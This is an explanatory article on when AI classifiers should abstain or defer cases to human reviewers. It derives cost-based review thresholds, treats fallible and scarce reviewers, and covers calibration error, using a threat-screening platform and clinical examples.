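# Deferral and abstention in AI classification: setting escalation thresholds when errors differ in cost

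## What it means for an AI classifier to abstain, defer or escalate

A classifier is a program that assigns cases to categories, such as whether a scan shows cancer or whether a payment is fraudulent. Most classifiers return an answer for every case, even when they are likely to be wrong, but some can instead abstain, defer or escalate. A classifier *abstains* when it gives no decision on a case. It *defers* when it passes the case to another decision-maker, the *reviewer*, who is usually a person. It *escalates* when it defers to someone with more authority or expertise, usually because the case may be serious.

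Deferral is attractive because it leaves routine cases to the classifier and lets people spend their time on the doubtful ones. Whether this makes high-stakes decisions safer depends on which cases the system defers, what the reviewer does with them, and how much harm each kind of error causes. These harms are rarely equal. A missed tumour, for example, is usually worse than a needless biopsy.

### One case, two thresholds

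Suppose a messaging platform screens for credible threats of violence. A credible threat is a *positive case*, and anything else is harmless. A user writes that a colleague will be sorry he came in on Monday, and the model assigns the message a 0.12 probability of being a credible threat. The operator has set two thresholds. The system *clears* a message below 0.02, treating it as harmless and taking no action, and *flags* a message at or above 0.40, treating it as positive. The range between the thresholds is the *review zone*, so this message goes to a reviewer. She reads the rest of the conversation, finds that the writer has been asking about the colleague's shifts, and escalates the case to a threat specialist. If the model had assigned the message 0.01, the system would have cleared it without anyone reading it.

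*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) analyses this arrangement for tasks such as fraud detection and content moderation. Its error estimates depend on *calibration*, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, about 12 in 100 messages that receive 0.12 should be threats. Each cleared case with probability *p* then adds *p* to the expected number of *false negatives*, or misses (positive cases treated as harmless), so 500 messages cleared at 0.01 each should contain about five threats. Each flagged case adds 1 − *p* to the expected number of *false positives* (harmless cases treated as positive).

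Muric and Minton expect no errors in the review zone because they assume a perfect reviewer. This large assumption keeps the algebra simple. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) drops the assumption and allows for a reviewer who may have information the model lacks, but may also be biased or inconsistent. It gives the example of a model that is poor at detecting non-pigmented melanoma and so passes such cases to a doctor who is even worse at it. It would be better for the model to decide these cases despite its uncertainty. A probability in the review zone is a reason to doubt the model, but it doesn't indicate whether the reviewer will do better.

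### A thousand cases

The usual performance measures are easiest to tell apart in a numerical example. The table shows how the system sorted an invented batch of 1,000 messages, 10 of them positive.

| | System clears | System defers | System flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | 6 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless cases | 940 | 48 | 2 | 990 |
| All cases | 946 | 50 | 4 | 1,000 |

*Coverage* is the share of cases the system decides alone, here 950 of 1,000, or 95%. *Selective risk* is the error rate among those 950. The system wrongly cleared six and wrongly flagged two, so its selective risk is 8 of 950, or 0.84%.

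The remaining measures require an assumption about the 50 deferred cases, which for now is that the reviewer gets them all right. The whole process then makes eight errors in 1,000 cases, an accuracy of 99.2%, but six of those errors are missed threats, out of only ten threats in total. The *false-negative rate*, the share of positive cases (here, threats) that the process misses, is 60%, and *sensitivity*, the share that it catches, is 40%. *Specificity*, the share of harmless cases that it treats as harmless, is 988 of 990, or 99.8%.

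Accuracy looks excellent here because harmless cases outnumber positive ones by 99 to 1. A program that cleared every message without reading it would be 99% accurate but catch no positive cases.

The *false omission rate* is the share of cleared cases that are positive, here 6 of 946, or 0.63%. It has the same numerator as the false-negative rate but a far larger denominator, so more than 99% of what a system clears can be harmless even when the system misses most of what it was built to find. This can happen even when the model is well calibrated. If the 946 cleared messages had an average predicted probability of 0.63%, we would expect about six threats among them.

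These misses are also hard to find later, since nobody reads cleared messages. An auditor who read 100 of the 946 at random would have about an even chance of finding no threat.

False-negative rates with different denominators are also easy to confuse. The system alone decided eight positive cases and cleared six of them, so its false-negative rate on the cases it kept is 75%. The rate for the whole process is 60%, because it also counts the two positives the reviewer caught. Both rates are legitimate, but only the second reflects the reviewer's decisions. If she had missed one of her two positives, it would rise to 70%, while coverage, selective risk and the 75% would not change.

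Accuracy is also a poor guide to how many cases need human review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 AI agents on 750 clinical audits, in which an agent reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether kidney injury followed a CT scan. Each answer came with a stated confidence, and an oversight policy determined which answers to accept and which to escalate to a clinician. Without human review, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the audits and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify at the same reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%, a difference of about 96 reviews per 1,000 audits. The paper argues that what matters about an agent's wrong answers is whether anything identifies them in time to send them to a person.

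### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar ones

A model may withhold a decision for largely unrelated reasons. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of the field by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), separates *ambiguity rejection* from *novelty rejection*.

A case is ambiguous when the model cannot recover the right relation between its input and the correct label. Often this is because the classes overlap. "You're dead on Saturday" may come from a stalker or from next weekend's opponent in a football league, and if the model receives only those words, more training examples will not help it separate the two. Information missing from the input, such as the rest of the conversation, would help. The other source of ambiguity in the survey, which more data also does not fix, is a model too simple for the task, such as one that can draw only straight boundaries between classes whose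 true boundary is curved.

An unfamiliar case is unlike anything in the training data. This can happen because the training set left out that kind of case, a sensor broke, the world changed after training, or someone built the input to fool the classifier. In the running example, it could be a threat in slang that is newer than the training set.

The difference matters for deferral because a review zone mainly catches ambiguous cases. Many common classifiers, including logistic regression and standard neural networks, learn how likely each label is given the input. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that such models generally don't learn how common that kind of input is, so they cannot detect that a case is new. The slang threat may receive a probability of 0.005, fall well below the lower threshold and pass without review. Catching it requires another mechanism, such as a separate filter that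 compares each case with the training data before the classifier runs. Because such a filter works independently of the classifier, it cannot take into account where the classifier tends to go wrong.

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) tests abstention when the measure of confidence does not suit the source of the uncertainty. It distinguishes uncertainty caused by sparse data, as with a new user of a film-recommendation service, from uncertainty caused by changed circumstances, as when tastes drift. If abstention works, accuracy on the remaining cases should rise or hold steady each time the confidence threshold is raised. With sparse data it nearly always did, and a simple count of past observations worked well enough as the measure of confidence. On film ratings split by date, the same count produced three reversals, where accuracy fell as the threshold rose, as many as abstaining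 at random. Signals based on recency or on disagreement between models cut the reversals to one or two. These were ranking tasks and the number of reversals is small, but the mechanism is general, because a large number of past observations does not justify confidence if conditions have since changed.

Disagreement between models is an old signal for deferral. The survey describes systems that run several models on a case and reject it when their predictions diverge, on the assumption that the case is ambiguous. Agreement is weaker evidence that a case is safe to decide, because models can make a *shared error*, in which several models, or several samples from one model, give the same wrong answer. The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent voters that would carry as much information as a panel whose errors are correlated. For example, five models that always err together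 count as one vote.

The reason for abstaining also helps determine who should take the case next. In the clinical audits of Chatrath and colleagues, an agent could answer yes or no, or return one of two indeterminate verdicts, "Lack of Data" and "Medically Ambiguous". A clerk may be able to find a missing laboratory value, but a complete record that supports two readings needs a clinician's judgement.

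### When nobody takes the case

So far we have assumed that someone will decide the deferred cases. Madras and colleagues wrote of their model's option to decline, "Often, a PASS is not the end of a decision-making sequence." Sometimes it is the end, and a default settles the case. Doku points out that in work on deferral, a human expert usually handles the cases the model declines, whereas in the ranking systems he studied, abstention often means that the system uses a standard ranking or withholds an intervention.

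If there is no reviewer and the platform lets undecided messages through, the two deferred threats join the six that the system cleared, and the false-negative rate rises from 60% to 80%. Accuracy falls only to 99.0%, the same score as the program that reads nothing. If the platform blocks undecided messages instead, the misses stay at six, but 48 harmless messages join the two wrongly flagged ones and specificity drops to 94.9%. Coverage and selective risk are the same in both cases as with a perfect reviewer, because neither measure depends on what happens to the deferred messages. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) makes the same distinction. Coverage and the error on accepted cases describe a system that may decline to decide, but once a declined case passes to another decision-maker, the output of the whole system is what matters.

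Some arrangements fall between a staffed review desk and having nobody to take the case. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) proposes that a software agent acting on a user's behalf should, when it pauses, first ask for the specific missing input or run one limited check. It should hand over to a human operator only if neither resolves the problem, and should explain what it tried, which condition it could not meet and what the operator has to decide. When an AI adviser abstains, the user must manage without the advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) observes that research has concentrated on when such systems should abstain, and that only a small literature examines how people respond when they do.

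### From reading cheques to learning to defer

The idea of letting a classifier abstain dates from 1957, when C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation published *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977). Chow studied a machine that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. Worn print and electrical noise made some characters doubtful, so he gave the machine the option to reject them. He also treated some errors as worse than others, since reading a four as an asterisk might do less harm than reading it as a nine. He treated a rejection as worse than a correct reading but usually much less harmful than an undetected error.

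Chow, by then at IBM, returned to the subject in a 1970 paper that is also included in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. The best rule, according to the paper, is to reject a character whenever the probability of its most likely reading falls below a set level. Rejected characters went for "rescan or manual inspection", so even then difficult cases could go to a person. Chow also noted that the machine would have read some of the rejected characters correctly, so the number of errors seldom falls by as much as the number of rejections rises.

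El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, traced their subject to Chow's two papers and adopted the name *selective classification*. They treat the system as a pair of functions, one that predicts and one, *g*, that selects. In the simplest version, *g* equals 1 when the system decides and 0 when it abstains. Coverage is the average of *g*. Selective risk is the average of the loss multiplied by *g*, divided by coverage. In the table, selective risk is 0.008 divided by 0.95. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the method to modern image classifiers. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their system answered for almost 60% of the images. For those images alone, they could guarantee with 99.9% probability an error rate of no more than 2%, counting an answer as correct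 if the true label was among the model's five best guesses.

*Learning to defer* addresses those other images. It is Madras and colleagues' term for training a model to account for the reviewer's own errors. Chow's fixed cost for a rejection is then a special case in which the reviewer's loss is the same on every example. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) likewise describes abstention as deferral to a single expert at a constant cost.

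Studies of whether abstaining, deferring or escalating makes decisions safer differ mainly in how realistically they represent the human reviewer. Theoretical work represents the reviewer as a cost or an error rate. Computer experiments use simulated or recorded human answers, and retrospective studies run a system on old scans and records whose outcomes are already known, so nobody acts on its output. Experiments with human reviewers show what people do with deferred cases, though their decisions generally don't affect a real patient or suspect. Prospective trials test the system and the reviewer together on live cases. Records from deployed systems cover by far the most decisions, but they seldom show how many positive cases the system cleared.

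## Decision theory: how costs determine which cases go to a person

An AI system that can clear a case, flag it or send it to a reviewer should choose the action with the lowest expected cost. Let *p* be the probability that the case is positive, *a* the cost of a false positive, *b* the cost of a false negative and *r* the cost of a review. Correct decisions cost nothing. The costs need not be in money, but they must share a unit. The examples below use the cost of one review, so *r* = 1.

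### Deriving the two thresholds

Clearing a case costs *b* if the case is positive and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is *pb*. Flagging a case costs *a* if it is harmless and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*a*. If the reviewer never makes a mistake, a review costs *r* either way.

A review is therefore cheaper than clearing when *r* < *pb*, or *p* > *r*/*b*. It is cheaper than flagging when *r* < (1 − *p*)*a*, or *p* < 1 − *r*/*a*. The review zone is where both hold:

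*r*/*b* < *p* < 1 − *r*/*a*

Of the two error costs, only the cost of a miss affects the lower threshold, because clearing a case can't cause a false alarm. Likewise, only the cost of a false alarm affects the upper threshold. An operator who decides that misses are twice as bad as previously thought should halve the lower threshold and leave the upper one unchanged.

Without a reviewer, the system should flag whenever (1 − *p*)*a* < *pb*, which means *p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*). At that probability, clearing and flagging both have an expected cost of *ab*/(*a* + *b*). At any other probability, one of them has a lower expected cost. A review is therefore worth at most *ab*/(*a* + *b*), and the review zone disappears if *r* exceeds that amount. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, gives the same thresholds and the same ceiling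 on *r*, and credits the ceiling to earlier work by Pietraszek.

If a review costs 1, a false alarm 5 and a miss 100, the review zone runs from 0.01 to 0.80. Without review, the threshold for flagging would be 5/105, or about 0.048. A review is never worth more than 4.76. For the message about the colleague, with *p* = 0.12, the expected cost is 12 to clear it, 4.40 to flag it and 1 to review it.

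### What a confidence threshold gets wrong

A simpler rule is to defer whenever the model's confidence is below 90%. With two classes, this means deferring when *p* is between 0.10 and 0.90. Under this rule, the system clears a message with *p* = 0.05 because the model is 95% confident that it is harmless. Clearing it has an expected cost of 5, compared with 4.75 for flagging and 1 for review, so the rule leads to the action with the highest expected cost. The rule also wastes reviews. At *p* = 0.85, it sends the message to review at a cost of 1, when flagging would have an expected cost of 0.75.

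The 90% rule is an instance of the rejection rule in Chow (1970), *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-class version, in which the system should reject a case when *p* lies between *c* and 1 − *c*, where *c* is the cost of a rejection and any error costs 1. Setting *a* = *b* = 1 in the formulas above gives the same result. The 90% rule is therefore right if both kinds of error are equally bad and a review costs a tenth as much as an error.

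In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) considers systems that cannot defer and whose errors differ in cost. When correct decisions cost nothing, his rule is to flag a case if its probability of being positive exceeds *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the cost of a false alarm and *b* is the cost of a miss. A system should therefore sometimes act as if the less likely answer were true. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

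In Elkan's example, the costs also differ from case to case. His bank earns 2% on a legitimate payment it approves and loses the full amount of a fraudulent one. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 15%, but a $2,000 payment once it passes about 3%. Elkan recommends training the classifier on the data as they are and then applying the costs to its probabilities, instead of changing the mix of training examples to make the classifier more cautious.

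A well-placed single threshold is also the right baseline for judging whether review is worth its cost. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a model that uses weather and river-flow data to judge whether the Columbia River is above 18°C, which can harm salmon. They measured costs in reviews, with illustrative values of 100 for a missed warm day and 3 for a false alarm, and assumed a perfect reviewer. With the usual cut-off of 0.5 and no review, the model's errors cost about 2.6 reviews a day. Using a separate estimate of the model's error risk to choose which days to defer reduced the cost by 78.4%, to 0.567.

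A system that never deferred, and only moved its single threshold to suit the error costs, achieved almost all of that saving, with a cost of 0.596. Human review added more when the system deferred based on the model's own confidence, which reduced the cost to 0.416.

Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, turn this comparison into a break-even price for a review. They take the error cost of a system with the best single threshold, subtract the cost of the errors the deferring system still makes on its own, and divide by the share of cases deferred. In the batch of 1,000 messages, the system deferred two threats and 48 harmless messages. Clearing all 50 would have cost 200 and flagging them all 240, so the reviews break even at 4 each compared with clearing. The break-even price would be lower if a single threshold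 could have separated some of the threats from the harmless messages.

### A reviewer who makes mistakes

Reviewers make mistakes, and the simplest way to account for this is to subtract their error rate from the confidence threshold. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives such a rule for software that reads fields from financial documents. A field is worth reviewing when the software's confidence in it is below 1, minus the reviewer's error rate, minus the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If reviewers leave 2% of fields wrong, the threshold is 97% for a field where an error costs 100 times as much as a review, and 78% where it costs 5 times as much. If an error costs no more than a review, no field is worth reviewing. The paper concludes that a single confidence threshold for all fields is generally not optimal.

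This rule has only one kind of error. To keep misses and false alarms apart, we need the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity. Suppose she catches 90% of the positive cases she sees and correctly dismisses 95% of the harmless ones. A review now costs 1 for her time, plus 100 × 0.10*p* for the threats she may miss, plus 5 × 0.05(1 − *p*) for the false alarms she may raise:

1 + 10*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*) = 1.25 + 9.75*p*

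This equals the cost of clearing, 100*p*, when *p* = 1.25/90.25, or about 0.014. It equals the cost of flagging, 5(1 − *p*), when *p* = 3.75/14.75, or about 0.25. The review zone, which ran from 0.01 to 0.80 with a perfect reviewer, now runs from 0.014 to 0.25. For a reviewer with sensitivity *s* and specificity *t*, the general formulas are:

lower threshold = (*r* + (1 − *t*)*a*) / (*sb* + (1 − *t*)*a*)

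upper threshold = (*ta* − *r*) / (*ta* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

Medicine has used these formulas for decades. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, considered a doctor who can withhold treatment, treat without testing, or order a test and act on the result. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below a "testing" threshold, treat without testing if it is above a "test-treatment" threshold, and test only if it is between the two. In AI classification, the human reviewer takes the place of the test. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give the two thresholds in the form shown above, with the cost and harm of the test in place of *r*. They trace part of the reasoning to 1884, when Peirce calculated the average profit from predicting tornadoes.

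The lower threshold has barely moved, but the upper one falls far because the reviewer sometimes misses threats. Without a reviewer, the system would flag every case above 0.048, and a flagged case can't be a miss. Sending such a case to a fallible reviewer risks a miss, which costs 100, to avoid a false alarm, which costs 5. At *p* = 0.5, flagging costs 2.50 and reviewing costs 6.13, of which 5 is the expected cost of the threats she would miss. Her false alarms have little effect on the upper threshold, which would be 0.79 if she had perfect sensitivity and a specificity of 0.95, but only 0.27 if she had perfect specificity and a sensitivity of 0.90.

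We can also see this by asking whether the reviewer's answer could change the decision. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues explain in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (2023) that a test is useful only if its result could move the probability of disease across the treatment threshold. Suppose a message has *p* = 0.5 and the reviewer calls it harmless. Because she misses one threat in ten, the probability falls only to about 0.095, twice the level above which flagging is better. When *p* is above 0.32, her calling a message harmless would not justify clearing it, even if the review were free.

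This calculation assumes that the reviewer's error rates are the same at every *p* and that her decision is final, but neither has to be true. If she can read the rest of the conversation, she may make almost no errors on the messages that the model scores at 0.5, and the formulas should then use her error rates on those messages. Experiments with human reviewers can provide these rates. An operator could also require a second opinion before clearing any message to which the model gave a high probability.

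Reviewer error also lowers the maximum value of a review. Böttcher and Felder show that this maximum is multiplied by *s* + *t* − 1, known as the Youden index. Here the index is 0.85, so the maximum falls from 4.76 to 4.05. If the reviewer decides by tossing a coin, the index is zero and the review has no value.

Yu and colleagues tested what happens when a system overestimates its reviewer. They simulated a reviewer with a single accuracy rate and proved that deferral raises overall accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on the deferred cases. On their river data, the model was right on 93.05% of the deferred cases, so a 90%-accurate reviewer lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while a 95%-accurate one raised it to 93.6%.

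When the reviewer was right only 70% of the time, a system that assumed the reviewer was always right incurred a cost of 1.994 a day. Putting the true accuracy into the formula reduced the cost to 1.563, partly because the system deferred on 36.8% of days instead of 44.0%. This was still more than double the 0.596 of the system that only moved its threshold, so in this case it would have been better not to use the reviewer at all.

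### More doubtful cases than reviewers

So far, every case that would benefit from a review has received one. When reviewers are scarce, the system should rank cases by how much a review saves, which is the cost of the better automatic action minus the cost of the review. The table uses the same costs as before, and the fallible reviewer again has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95.

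| *p* | Cost to clear | Cost to flag | Saving, perfect reviewer | Saving, fallible reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.50 | 4.98 | −0.50 | −0.80 |
| 0.02 | 2.00 | 4.90 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 0.048 | 4.76 | 4.76 | 3.76 | 3.05 |
| 0.12 | 12.00 | 4.40 | 3.40 | 1.98 |
| 0.50 | 50.00 | 2.50 | 1.50 | −3.63 |
| 0.90 | 90.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −9.53 |

A perfect review saves the most at *p* = 0.048, where the model is 95% confident that the message is harmless. It saves less than half as much at *p* = 0.5, where the model is least certain about the message but flagging is clearly better than clearing. At 0.048, flagging and clearing have the same expected cost, and that cost is high. Sending the most uncertain message to the fallible reviewer does more harm than good.

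Yu and colleagues prove that with *k* reviews available, the best policy is to review the *k* cases with the largest savings, or fewer if fewer than *k* cases offer a saving. Each extra review then saves no more than the one before. A shortage of reviewers changes the thresholds in the same way as a higher review cost. If a perfect reviewer only has time for messages where she saves at least 2, the review zone runs from 0.03 to 0.40, as it would at *r* = 3.

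Muric and Minton also start from a fixed review budget when setting two thresholds, but they count correct decisions instead of costs. If the goal is accuracy, reviewing a case is worth the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, so the system should send reviewers the cases with *p* closest to 0.5. They point out that this rule depends on the goal. For F1, a score that combines sensitivity with the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, the best single cut-off is never above 0.5 and the review zone need not be symmetric.

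Muric and Minton simulated 10,000 cases at a time and tried 900 pairs of thresholds to show how F1 changes with the share of cases reviewed. With probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, reviewing 20% of cases gave an F1 of about 0.93 at best, and further reviews added less and less. On their company's system for matching records, they report an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of record pairs reviewed. However, they had no correct answers to check this figure against, and calculated it from the system's own probabilities, assuming that these were calibrated and that the reviewers made no mistakes.

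Muric and Minton note that the framework can accommodate unequal costs, but they leave that extension to others. It would need a wider search than theirs, because they never set the upper threshold below 0.50 and the best zone for our fallible reviewer ends at 0.25.

Some errors are also easier for a reviewer to correct than others. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) scores each answer from a language model by multiplying its risk of being wrong by the severity of the error and by how easily a reviewer could correct it, then dividing by the cost of the review. The paper compares this ranking with a ranking by risk alone on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review 144. Nearly all the answers that each ranking selected were wrong, but about 102 of the errors selected by the value ranking could be corrected from the available evidence, compared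 with about 43 of those selected by risk alone.

However, in one run broken down by error type, the value ranking left every answer that overstated a finding's scope unreviewed, because such errors are hard to correct. Weighted by severity, it left more error unreviewed than the risk ranking did. The test also credited only corrections that a fixed rule could make and involved no human reviewers. Finding a threat or a tumour may matter a great deal even if the first reviewer can't resolve the case, because she can still escalate it.

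### Where the costs come from

The obvious objection is that nobody knows *b*. Missed threats have no standard cost, and a platform, its users and the police would each assign a different one. Hu calls the cost terms a source of subjectivity and notes that the application may suggest costs for errors, but the costs of rejecting a case are generally unknown.

De Rooij and colleagues reviewed studies that compared the probability of disease at which clinicians say they would start treatment with the threshold calculated from the harms of the disease and the treatment. For tuberculosis, the clinicians' thresholds were much higher than the calculated ones. In Rwanda, 28 health workers gave an average of 52.5%, while the calculated thresholds ranged from 2.7% to 11.9%. In India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, 242 health workers gave a threshold of 25%, while the calculated thresholds ranged from 2.0%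 to 5.9%.

Since the threshold is *a*/(*a* + *b*), we can translate these answers into relative costs. A threshold of 2.7% implies that missing a case is 36 times as bad as treating someone needlessly. A threshold of 52.5% implies that needless treatment is slightly worse than missing a disease that often kills, and few clinicians would agree with that if asked directly.

Part of the gap may come from how people weigh responsibility. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that clinicians give a death caused by unjustified treatment more weight than it has in the calculations. Including cost and regret in the Rwandan study raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%. The threshold also depends on the patient's condition. In a South African study of hypothetical patients with HIV, it was 3.4% for an unstable hospital patient with possible tuberculosis and 79.6% for a stable one, so a single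 value of *b* for a missed case of tuberculosis would be wrong for both.

People who agree on the facts can still assign inconsistent costs. Elkan's example is a well-known German loan dataset, which came with a cost of 5 for lending to a customer who defaults, 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. But refusing a loan has the same effect on the bank's cash whoever applied, so a refusal should not cost 1 in one case and 0 in the other. The 1 represents a missed profit and the 5 a lost loan, and they are measured from different starting points. Elkan advises measuring all gains and losses from the bank's position before the decision, which makes this mistake harder to make.

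One reply to the objection is that people who refuse to state costs still assume them. Sayin, Yang and colleagues argue in *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models* that anyone who compares models by accuracy has already chosen a cost without realising it, and has probably chosen badly. When a model can abstain, ranking by accuracy treats a wrong answer as no worse than no answer.

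Thresholds imply costs in the same way. The messaging platform's thresholds of 0.02 and 0.40 are optimal with a perfect reviewer if a miss costs as much as 50 reviews and a false alarm as much as 1.67, a ratio of 30 to 1. With the fallible reviewer, the same thresholds imply a cost of about 75 reviews for a miss and 7 for a false alarm, a ratio of less than 11 to 1. An outsider therefore needs to know both the platform's thresholds and how good its reviewers are to judge how seriously it takes missed threats.

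Another reply is that many decisions don't require an exact figure. With a perfect reviewer, a message with *p* = 0.12 should go to review as long as a miss costs more than 8.3 reviews and a false alarm more than 1.14. People who put the cost of a miss at 50 reviews and people who put it at 500 agree about this message. They disagree only about messages with *p* between 0.002 and 0.02, and the operator can count those messages before anyone tries to settle the exact cost. Böttcher and Felder describe a medical version of this approach, Vickers and Elkin's decision-curve analysis, which takes the probability of disease as given and finds the range of cost ratios that would justify a test.

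On the river data, Yu and colleagues varied the cost of a miss from 1 to 500 times the cost of a review. The share of days deferred rose from 1.7% to 44.0%, but it had already reached 44.0% when a miss cost 100 reviews, so choosing 100 or 500 would have led to the same number of reviews. The choice mattered at the low end, where deferral cost slightly more than letting the model decide everything if a miss cost 5 reviews, but 19.2% less if a miss cost 10.

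If the range of plausible costs straddles a threshold, one option is to minimise the worst-case *regret*, the difference between what an action costs and what the best action would have cost. Suppose everyone agrees only that a miss costs between 10 and 500 reviews, and a message has *p* = 0.03. If the true figure is 500, clearing the message costs 14 more than reviewing it. If the true figure is 10, clearing is best, reviewing costs 0.70 more and flagging costs 4.55 more. Reviewing therefore has the smallest worst-case regret.

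Horowitz and Lee (2026), in *Binary Classification with the Maximum Score Model and Linear Programming*, prove that when the data do not settle which side of the threshold a case is on, leaving it unclassified is the best choice, provided that abstaining has no larger worst-case regret than either answer. That condition could easily fail if the reviewer is slow or unreliable. The method also needs a relative weight for misses and false alarms, so it handles uncertainty about the case but not about the costs.

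Another weakness of applying minimax regret to the costs themselves is that the result depends on the ends of the range. If the highest plausible cost of a miss is 500 reviews, the system should clear a message with *p* = 0.001. If someone argues for 5,000 instead, the same message goes to review, even though nobody has learned anything new about the message.

Organisations can also set limits instead of costs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) sets one limit on how many positive cases the system may reject and another on how many harmless ones, then searches for thresholds that satisfy both. A platform might prefer to limit errors directly, for example by requiring the whole process to miss no more than 5% of threats. Statistical methods can check whether a system meets such a limit. People can debate a limit more easily than a cost, but every limit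 still implies a cost. If meeting the 5% limit requires setting the lower threshold at 0.002, the least suspicious messages in the queue contain one threat per 500, and the platform pays for up to 500 reviews to prevent one miss.

The hardest part of the objection is that different people bear the costs. The platform pays the reviewers, a false alarm harms the user who made a bad joke, and a miss harms the colleague. The formulas add these costs together as if they fell on one person. If the platform counts only a tenth of the harm to the colleague, *b* falls from 100 to 10 and the lower threshold rises from 0.01 to 0.10. The system would then clear a message with a 5% chance of being a credible threat, and this would be the right decision under the platform's weighting of the costs.

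A formula cannot determine whose harm should count, or how much. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* states that operators must either estimate the costs and the reviewer's error rate or set them through a documented policy process. Documentation would at least let the people affected by the errors see what value the operator has put on those errors, and object.

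## Statistical theory: estimating thresholds and guaranteeing error rates

The cost formulas treat *p*, the probability that a case is positive, as known, but a classifier only estimates it. Suppose a model gives a group of messages a 0.005 probability of being threats, but 3% of them are threats. With the earlier costs of 1 for a review, 5 for a false alarm and 100 for a miss, the system clears these messages at an expected cost of 3 each, although sending them to a perfect reviewer would cost only 1 each. Operators therefore need labelled cases, whose true class is known, either to correct the model's probabilities or to set the thresholds directly.

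### Small errors near the lower threshold

*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) derives exactly how much miscalibration adds to the expected cost of errors when a system must either clear or flag each case. Miscalibration adds nothing unless it changes the decision. When it does, it adds (*a* + *b*) times the distance between the true frequency and the threshold, where *a* and *b* are the costs of the two kinds of error.

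The same reasoning applies to a review zone. Clearing a case that should have gone to review costs *b* times the distance between the true frequency and the lower threshold. Flagging one that should have gone to review costs *a* times the distance to the upper threshold. If the true frequency is inside the review zone and 0.02 from the threshold, the loss per message is 2 at the lower threshold and 0.1 at the upper. Near the lower threshold, overestimating the frequency wastes at most one review, but underestimating it can lead to a miss that costs 100.

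Measures of average calibration error can hide such errors. To calculate the *expected calibration error*, we group cases by predicted probability, take the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Suppose a model gives 900 of 1,000 messages a 0.005 probability of being a threat, 1.5% of them are threats, and the model is perfectly calibrated on the other 100. Its expected calibration error is only 0.009, but the operator expects 4.5 threats among the 900 cleared messages, and on average there are 13.5.

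One proposed remedy is to give underestimates more weight. *Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers* gives an invented example of 100 patients in five groups by cancer risk, with an expected calibration error of 0.0675. Weighting underestimates of risk five times as heavily as overestimates raises this to 0.1275. More than half of the weighted error comes from ten patients with a predicted risk of 45% and an actual cancer rate of 60%. However, the weighting does not depend on the decision thresholds. With a review zone from 0.01 to 0.80, these errors would do no harm, because the correct probabilities would lead to the same decision for every group.

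A low expected calibration error limits the damage, but not by much when misses are costly. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, consider a system that can only clear or flag, with costs scaled so that a miss and a false alarm add up to 1. They prove that the average loss from trusting the model's probabilities is no larger than the expected calibration error. In our example the two costs add up to 105, so an error of 0.009 guarantees only that the loss is below 0.95 per message, compared with 1 per message for reviewing them all. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) also describes the bound as loose.

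Rossellini and colleagues add that nobody can reliably estimate the expected calibration error in many practical settings, because a model may give almost every case a different probability. They propose the *cutoff calibration error*, which checks ranges of probabilities instead. It multiplies the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each range by the share of cases in that range, then takes the largest product. Ordinary samples are enough to estimate this error, and it still limits the loss from a sensible threshold rule. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) offers another measure with the same two aims.

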